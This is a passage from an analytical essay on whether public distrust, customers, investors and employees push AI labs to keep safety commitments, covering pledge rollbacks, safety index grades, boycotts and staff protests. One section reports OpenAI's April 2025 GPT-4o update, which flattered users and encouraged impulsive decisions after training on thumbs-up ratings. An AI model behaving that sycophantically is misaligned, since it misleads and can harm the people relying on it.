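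Critics were not persuaded. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, disputed the political justification. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argued that the companies had themselves stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the promise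 was weaker from the start than many people assumed.

Anthropic did take on new duties. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, reports on the risks of its models, some of which require outside review. The February rewrite was stricter about disclosure but looser overall, because reports can't stop a model as the old pledge could have. A further revision in April 2026 made the policy stricter by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It is unclear whether the July revision made the policy stricter or looser. Anthropic must now disclose when it cuts material from a public report, but it guarantees the uncut version to only 200 employees, where previously nearly all staff would have seen it.

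Some of the growth in policy documents came from new laws. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Researchers scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, based on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Two of the researchers independently judged every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

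Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, with 11 scoring zero, and 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92% for watermarking, is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically.

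A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 43% for the eight that signed in September 2023, and the researchers suspect the first group's business already fitted the commitments. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did to meet them, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitments had any effect.

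The AI Safety Index covers a wider range of practices. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six categories. They applied absolute standards rather than ranking the companies, and each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. Out of a maximum of 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The three companies that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

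The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after its staff were already using it widely inside the company, so those tests could not have prevented an accident during that earlier use.

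The review NPR covered in July 2026, which found labs backing away from safety, is this same index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) is a radio interview about the index, so it should not count as a second study.

The index has critics too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards. Readers who find the grades too harsh can still check the finding about pause pledges against the published policies it rests on, and those from OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

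The grades also allow a rough comparison of labs under different amounts of public pressure. Laughlin's polling shows how net trust in each brand changed between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Lab | Change in net trust | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | −5.5 | D | F |
| Meta | −5.0 | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | +6.0 | C | C |

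If losing trust made a lab more careful, Meta, OpenAI and xAI should all have improved, but only Meta did. OpenAI's drop may be due to rounding, since the institute lists its score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another. xAI's drop is clearer, but its safety failures could easily have lowered public trust as well as its grade. Reviewers failed it on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make fake nude images of others, including minors.

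These comparisons have other weaknesses. The winter grades date from partway through the period the trust figures cover. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use for the summer edition, and xAI didn't return its survey, so a grade could fall without any change in the company's practice.

### What labs spend on safety

OpenAI made the best-known spending promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to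 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI pledged part of the computing power it had in 2023 for safety work, so even if it kept the promise, that share would shrink as its total grew. For example, if a lab sets aside 20 of its 100 units of computing power and its total then grows to 1,000, the share falls from 20% to 2%.

Any loss of public trust over the broken pledge was too small to show in national polls. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose by eight points in the year after the team collapsed. Most people had probably never heard of the pledge, which makes it hard to argue that public disapproval can enforce such promises.

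Most AI companies don't disclose how many people work on safety. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff were on their safety teams, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes. The institute didn't try to assess spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

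OpenAI gave the institute one large figure, the $25 billion that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has committed to health research and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI's answer didn't say how much would go to each cause. The foundation's support for independent testing, industry standards and safety research may well be valuable, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

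Published research is easier to count, but the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found don't show how many people worked on them or what share of the labs' research they made up. A lab that becomes more secretive could also publish less while spending more on safety.

### Policy steps and trust, year by year

If falling trust pushes labs to be careful, they should tighten their policies when trust falls and relax them when it rises. The Bentley-Gallup survey takes place every spring, so each policy step can be roughly compared with the trust levels measured before and after it. The table's trust figures show the percentage of Americans in that survey who trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which was 21% in 2023.

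| Date | Step | Direction | Trust, survey before and after | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Sept 2023 | White House commitments | Stricter | 21% → 23% | No |
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic's first framework | Stricter | 21% → 23% | No |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Stricter | 21% → 23% | No |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Stricter | 23% → 31% | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Stricter | 23% → 31% | No |
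| Oct 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 | Unclear | 23% → 31% | – |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's version 2.1 | Unclear | 23% → 31% | – |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revision | Looser | 23% → 31% | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Looser | 31% → 27% | No |
| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on ASL-3 | Stricter | 31% → 27% | Yes |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser | 31% → 27% | No |
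| April 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.1, mostly clarifications | Unclear | 31% → 27% | – |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains power over outside reviews | Stricter | 31% → 27% | Yes |

Of the ten steps with a clear direction, three went the way the theory predicts. The count excludes Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos in spring 2026 because that was a release decision rather than a policy change. Including it would make the count four out of eleven. The count also gives a small change in who approves reviewers the same weight as the end of the pledge to pause, which favours the theory.

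This apparent evidence against public pressure assumes that labs respond to whether trust is rising or falling. They may instead respond to how low it is, which would reverse the result. Trust was lowest in 2023 and 2024, when the labs wrote their first frameworks, and higher in 2025, shortly before Anthropic's biggest retreat. If 21% and 23% count as low and 31% as high, and labs respond to the latest survey, seven of the ten steps fit this theory. If labs instead respond to changes in trust a year later, three of the seven steps that can be checked fit. The data don't show which theory is right, and anyone who chooses one after seeing the results can choose the one that supports their view.

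The early steps are also a poor test of any version of the claim. In 2023 the labs had no safety frameworks, so whatever they published first was bound to count as stricter. By 2025 the labs had policies they could weaken, a new administration favoured the AI industry, and competition was stronger. Any of these could explain the turn towards looser policies, even if public opinion had no effect.

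The survey figures are also uncertain. Measured trust rose by two points from 2023 to 2024, but the margins of error were 1.8 and 2.1 points, which gives a margin of up to about 2.8 points on the difference. Trust may therefore not have risen at all that year, and three of the theory's seven failures depend on that rise. The survey question is also about "businesses", while eight of the thirteen steps are Anthropic's alone. Anthropic's share is high partly because its public changelog makes its revisions easy to find.

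Even a perfect match would not have proved much, because four surveys give only three changes in trust. If policy were equally likely to move either way each year, regardless of public opinion, it would still have a one-in-eight chance of matching the prediction all three times.

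## Whether customers and investors make labs pay for distrust

Customers have made labs change course within days, but mostly over things they can see, such as a chatbot's personality or the published terms of a contract. They have little influence over testing and security, which they can't see. Investors could in principle apply more pressure, but the little evidence available suggests they care mainly about growth.

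### Why distrust rarely costs a lab a sale

The market makes a lab safer only if customers who distrust it find a safer one and switch, and the lab then notices the loss, works out why they left and fixes the problem. Most distrust doesn't lead to all of these steps. Chatbot use rose while attitudes to AI became more negative, so many people evidently keep using products whose makers they don't trust.

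Finding a safer lab is the hardest part. A user can tell within minutes that a chatbot is slow or writes badly, but can't tell from talking to it whether the lab tested if the model would help someone make biological weapons, or whether thieves could copy its weights. Safety is what economists call a credence quality, one that buyers can't judge even after using the product.

Suppose two labs each charge $20 a month, and thorough testing costs one of them $2 per subscriber. Customers would pay $3 extra for the safer model if they could recognise it. But both labs advertise their commitment to safety, so customers can't tell which model is safer and won't pay extra for either. The lab that tests thoroughly therefore earns $2 less per subscriber and gains no extra customers.

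Independent ratings could help, but the AI Safety Index's grades in summer 2026 were a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI, which gave customers little reason to switch. Even a perfectly informed customer has little selfish reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, because if a model helps somebody start an epidemic, people who chose a safer model can catch the disease too.

Customers also care about things other than trust. A survey of chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), found that ChatGPT's users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for choosing it than better answers. Switching is fairly easy, though. Fortune (2026) cited data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that one in five AI users already used several apps. But people with several apps can gradually move from one to another without cancelling anything, and the lab they leave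 sees only a dip in use.

A lab also can't tell from a cancellation alone what went wrong. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that OpenAI was losing subscribers and had missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. A manager reading those figures would probably try to improve the coding product before improving the safety tests.

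### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

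The problem then got through review. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong with the model's behaviour, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users.

After two days of watching how people used the update and what they said about it, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. By then the update was a big story. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it, and he called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". OpenAI published its much fuller explanation on May 2.

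In that second post, OpenAI promised to change its internal process as well as the product. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if users liked the model. In some cases it would also let volunteers try a model before release.

Distrust isn't the most likely cause of any of this. Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for how models should behave has a section against sycophancy, so the update was faulty by the company's own standards. Engineers had good reason to fix it even without press coverage. Press coverage more plausibly explains why the second post was so detailed. Outsiders will also struggle to check whether OpenAI kept its promise, because launches it blocks internally leave no public trace.

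The episode gives reason to doubt that customers will push labs towards safety, because their approval helped to cause the fault. OpenAI used customers' ratings in training, and then decided to go ahead because users responded well in tests.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

Three months later, customers pushed OpenAI away from caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts without notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts in Japanese and English from August 8 and 9 and found that users often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an "AI boyfriend".

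OpenAI gave in almost at once. On August 8 Altman told Reddit users that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users had it back by default, according to Willison. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that people were cancelling subscriptions at the time. OpenAI could therefore see both the cancellations and the reason for them, which is rare.

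When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, customers got their way more fully than in the other three cases covered here, and the change may well have made ChatGPT less safe for some of them. In May, OpenAI had listed emotional over-reliance among the dangers of an overly agreeable model. The restored version was not the faulty April update, but some of those who most wanted it back relied on it emotionally. OpenAI (2026) gave more ordinary reasons for some subscribers, who had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

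OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, despite the renewed protests that TechRadar described. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it, ITPro reported. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, so a group can be large and devoted to a product and still matter little commercially. The protesters did get something lasting, since OpenAI said GPT-4o had influenced the tone of its later models.

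### The boycott over the Pentagon agreement

The boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 is a better test of market pressure, because users distrusted a particular lab for a particular reason and had an obvious alternative. On February 27, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal with limits that Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described as similar to Anthropic's. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) put the campaign's size at over 1.5 million people, and Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* later cited the campaign's own count of about 2.5 million pledges to unsubscribe.

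The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower measured what people did rather than what they pledged. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday were almost four times Friday's level, and that one-star reviews rose by 775%. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, became the top app in Apple's US store the same day.

Actual use fell less. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than the week before. Much of the drop may therefore have been a normal weekend lull. Visits to the website fell by 17% in a week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

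On Monday, March 2, OpenAI announced new contract language. The original text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new text rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and covers data bought from commercial brokers, such as locations and browsing histories. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the old wording would have left this data available. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

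This concession was real but limited. The agreement that the boycotters objected to stayed in force, and the new language did not address weapons. It prohibits "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, which may still allow the military to gather information about Americans while looking for something else. The two sides had not yet formally signed the change when Axios reported it. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations raised more doubts about how far the company would go for the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the new wording but told the public not to depend on it, writing that the world "should not have to rely on trust in AI labs", as TechRadar reported.

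There is good evidence that the backlash caused the change. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework a deal that was only days old, and his admission that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" is more credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI. It is harder to know whose anger mattered, because customers, civil liberties advocates and some OpenAI staff were objecting at the same time, and Altman first made that admission in a message to employees. OpenAI also acted before it could have known how much revenue it would lose.

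OpenAI seems to have lost little. At the end of March, TechCrunch (2026) cited card-spending data from the firm Indagari showing that OpenAI was still gaining paid subscribers. Claude's paying consumers increased by 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). But TechCrunch attributed much of Claude's growth to Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and Claude Cowork, a tool for office workers that Anthropic had released in January. Lee's figures also show that Claude climbed from 124th place in Apple's store on January 28 to the twenties by February 22, before the Pentagon contract collapsed.

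The timing of Claude's success shows that market success is a poor measure of safety. On February 24, four days before its app reached number one, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Axios covered both events in one article and suggested that consumers might reward a company for choosing safety over competitive power. Consumers rewarded a refusal that led the news, and either didn't know or didn't mind that the same company had just weakened its most important safety promise.

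Some customers, including very large ones, want fewer restrictions. The Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). About 830,000 people would have to cancel a $20 monthly subscription for a full year to cost OpenAI that much. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing its demands, which restricted military contractors from using Anthropic's products. This was the harshest punishment any customer gave a lab in this episode. Anthropic and OpenAI's later pledges to slow down also worried some of the startups that buy from them, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein).

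### The hidden restriction in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, along with a 319-page document on its safety. Readers learned from it that a less capable model would answer requests for help with some kinds of advanced AI development, and that users would not be told of the switch. AI researchers were furious about the secrecy, and some also objected to the restriction itself. One of them, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it.

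Anthropic backed down on the secrecy the next day. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right". Anthropic kept the restriction but said users would now see when Fable 5 handed a request to the older Opus 4.8, and software developers would get a reason for each refusal.

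Here the protest clearly caused the change, as nothing else of note happened in those 24 hours. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public earlier that month, which gave it another reason to avoid a long dispute. But the change improved honesty towards customers more than it reduced danger from the model. The restriction was never purely a safety measure. Anthropic defended it partly as a way to keep foreign adversaries from catching up, and partly by pointing to its terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing AI systems.

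The protesters were also unusual because they were experts who read a long technical document within a day or so of its release and understood what one passage meant for their own work. Most customers will never do this. The protesters could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction, so a lab that wanted to avoid similar protests might decide to publish less.

### When boycotted companies give in

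These cases fit fairly well with research on older boycotts, much of it by the sociologist Brayden King. His *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and attention had a stronger effect if the company's reputation had recently declined.

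A later study of the same years included 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The rate for boycotts in general is probably lower, since the study counted only campaigns that reached one of five national newspapers. Concessions can also be small. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, gives the example of Toyota, which withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had called racist. Toyota also promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses, but other companies offer nothing and advertise their virtues instead.

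King found that a boycott's success usually depends little on lost sales, because people keep buying out of habit and many boycotters were never customers. He said in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. If that holds for AI, QuitGPT's 2.5 million pledges mattered mainly because they made news. That would also explain why OpenAI conceded within three days even though its paid subscriptions kept growing.

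King found that a company's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. If those daily falls add up, a company worth $100 billion would lose about $3.5 billion over five days of coverage. According to BYU's summary, an earlier study by King and Sarah Soule of 28 years of protests found that share prices fell by an average of 0.4% to 1%, and that larger protests did no more damage than small ones.

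In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about how AI companies involve the public in their work. One of them, who worked at a large company that developed both products and research, said that five years of bad headlines about the tech industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue".

This is one employee's impression, but it is consistent with King's results. Share prices often move by 0.7% in a day for no obvious reason, so an employee could easily miss an effect that shows up in an average of many boycotts. The interviews also took place between September 2022 and January 2023, when chatbots brought in little revenue and large tech companies made their money from other products. Since then, users have switched chatbots over a single weekend in response to headlines.

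The interviewee's remark has held up reasonably well on revenue, at least for OpenAI in the month after the boycott began. But OpenAI and Anthropic both made concessions before they could have measured any lasting financial damage, which suggests that labs can't ignore bad headlines.

The labs also conceded faster than King's more recent advice suggests. In 2011 he thought admired companies should concede early, before coverage built up. By 2017 there were so many boycotts that he wondered whether companies might do better to "wait it out". If labs come to the same view, they may stop reversing decisions as quickly as they did in 2025 and 2026. Conceding was easy because the labs gave up little each time. None of the concessions required a lab to delay a new model, and no boycott has yet tested whether customers could win such a delay.

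### What investors and insurers respond to

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded during any of these episodes, so angry users couldn't push down a share price as they could with the companies King studied. Google and Meta are listed, but they also have very large advertising businesses, which makes it hard to isolate a chatbot scandal's effect on their share prices.

The share prices of companies that depend on OpenAI give some idea of what investors watch. In April 2026, after the report that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue, Oracle's shares fell by 7.7%, CoreWeave's by 7.4% and SoftBank's by 10%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Those falls are at least ten times the average daily effect of a boycott in King's data. The comparison is rough, because investors were worried about whether OpenAI could pay for $600 billion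 in computing commitments, which would alarm them in any industry. But a lab under this pressure has a strong reason not to delay a model for another two months of tests.

A stock market listing could make a lab somewhat more sensitive to distrust, because investors' reactions to bad publicity would show in its share price every day. A listed company must also tell investors about its main risks, and they can sue over what it leaves out. That threat encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, so a warning that public distrust could hurt sales is weak evidence that the company has changed how it tests its models.

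Insurers could in theory reward safety that users can't observe, by demanding test results before selling a policy and charging careless labs more. But to set those premiums they need a record of past claims, and there is none for the worst harms that AI might cause. They may prefer to exclude AI from their policies altogether. A lab would then have to pay for its own accidents, which gives it some reason to be careful, but an exclusion treats careful and careless labs alike and removes the insurer's reason to inspect either.

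A lab also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026. Its owners would lose no more from a $5 trillion catastrophe than from a $1 trillion one, so financial pressure gives them the least reason to prevent additional harm in the largest disasters.

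## How employees and recruits carry public distrust into labs

Employees have won larger concessions, including the end of a military contract, from AI companies than customers have. But they mostly acted on their own convictions or interests, and used public distrust to argue for what they already wanted. The largest concession, Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, lasted less than seven years.

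### Why a few researchers can outweigh millions of users

A lab's staff can see safety practices that its customers cannot check. A researcher may know whether a team ran a test, how much time the team had and who overruled the result.

Researchers are also expensive to lose. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, studied protests by AI researchers and tech workers between 2013 and 2019, using a definition of bargaining power from labour economics. One side has power if it can harm the other by refusing to agree, and can avoid or withstand the harm to itself. AI specialists can do both, because their employers struggle to replace them and they can find equally well-paid work elsewhere. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A $500,000 salary equals a year's revenue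 from about 2,100 subscribers paying $20 a month, and the lab presumably thinks the researcher is worth more than that.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made the same point in 2019 when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

Many researchers also care what their peers think of their employer. Belfield credits much of their success to a shared culture with strong norms of responsibility, which they pick up at the same few conferences. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. Labs are therefore sensitive to their reputation among researchers, which can differ a lot from their reputation among the public.

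This power is limited because few tech workers belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements stop many from speaking publicly even after they leave. Belfield also warned that it could shrink if more people trained in AI, if the work needed less skill, or if newcomers didn't share the older researchers' culture.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The tech news site Gizmodo revealed the contract the following March (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a clear policy against ever building warfare technology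 (excerpted in the Software Ethics Casebook). More than a thousand AI researchers signed another letter in support, and about a dozen employees resigned.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already tried to calm the staff. Fortune (2018) reported that she told a town hall meeting in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. On June 1 she told employees that Google would not renew the contract. Later that month Google published its AI principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract.

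There is good evidence that the protest caused these decisions. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's account of the June meeting, where Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her explanation deserves more weight than a press release because it was unflattering and she gave it to staff at the time of the decision. "Backlash" could mean bad headlines as well as angry employees, but *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that Google hoped to head off a staff rebellion. The principles also partly met a demand in the employees' letter.

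The concession was narrower than it looked. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google kept working on Maven until March 2019 and did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts. Two months after the Maven decision, employees learned of Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. In an email, two of them called organising against one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

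Google removed the weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. A year later, a Pentagon deal more directly tested how much influence employees still had. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000, a quarter as many as protested in 2018. Google kept the deal and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

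The new contract could weaken Google's safeguards. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request and could not veto how the military used its models. Under the contract, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that the contract does not oblige the Pentagon to comply.

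Several things had weakened the staff's position since 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had made workers less powerful and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them. The change may extend beyond Google. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence, mostly from outside academic journals, that large AI companies were doing more military work with less resistance from workers.

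OpenAI's staff did better than Google's that year, perhaps because customers were angry too. OpenAI faced internal dissent, at least one senior resignation and a consumer boycott over its Pentagon deal, and it agreed to new wording within days. Google's deal attracted much less public attention, and the experts Nolan interviewed thought its terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Employees may now need public anger to help them win what Google's staff won largely by themselves in 2018, though two companies are too few to prove this.

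### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can expose a lab's safety failures only if they are free to talk. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Departing staff who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

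Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that documents leaked to Vox the following Wednesday cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. Piper's second article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, described two cases in which people had seven days to decide whether to sign. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI said it could stop him from selling his shares.

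Altman and two other executives answered employees' questions about the agreements at a meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit paperwork and released most former staff from them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

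Exposure in the press clearly triggered the reversal, but we can explain it without public distrust of AI. OpenAI's current employees had their own shares and freedom at stake. The company was also in a weak position to resist them, because Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month and Leike had publicly questioned its commitment to safety.

The change was easier to verify than most because every former employee who received the letter could check it. It removed a large financial penalty for warning the public about an unsafe model, though it did not directly make any model safer. Anthropic also faced questions about its own agreements. In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish wrote on the company's behalf that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was now free to say so, though Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations.

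### Recruits who tell rivals why they chose Anthropic

Job candidates can influence labs they turn down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said this. He considers this part of a "Race to the Top", in which competition for talent spreads good practices.

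This is plausible, because a lab can learn more from a rejected job offer than from a cancelled subscription. If it loses three researchers it badly wanted and all three mention outside testing, it knows what to change. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and his explanation of the mechanism includes no practice, rival or date that an outsider could check. Also, a company that is "much more interested" in X may do no more than talk about it.

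Two of Anthropic's critics partly support the claim. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (November 2026) credited Anthropic with "important precedents for safety and transparency", despite having left the company partly over doubts that it had made the world better off. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that Anthropic has "probably" improved some of its competitors' safety practices. These concessions are stronger evidence than praise from an ally. But both they and the safety frameworks that rivals published after Anthropic's are evidence of Anthropic's general influence, and don't show that recruits were responsible for it.

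Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the dynamic "cool" but worries that it could mislead rivals. Candidates at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may mention X to please the interviewers. If they then repeat it to the companies they turned down, those companies will overestimate how much X matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. A rival that adopts a useful test for this mistaken reason still has the test, but may drop it after noticing that candidates actually choose on pay or prestige.

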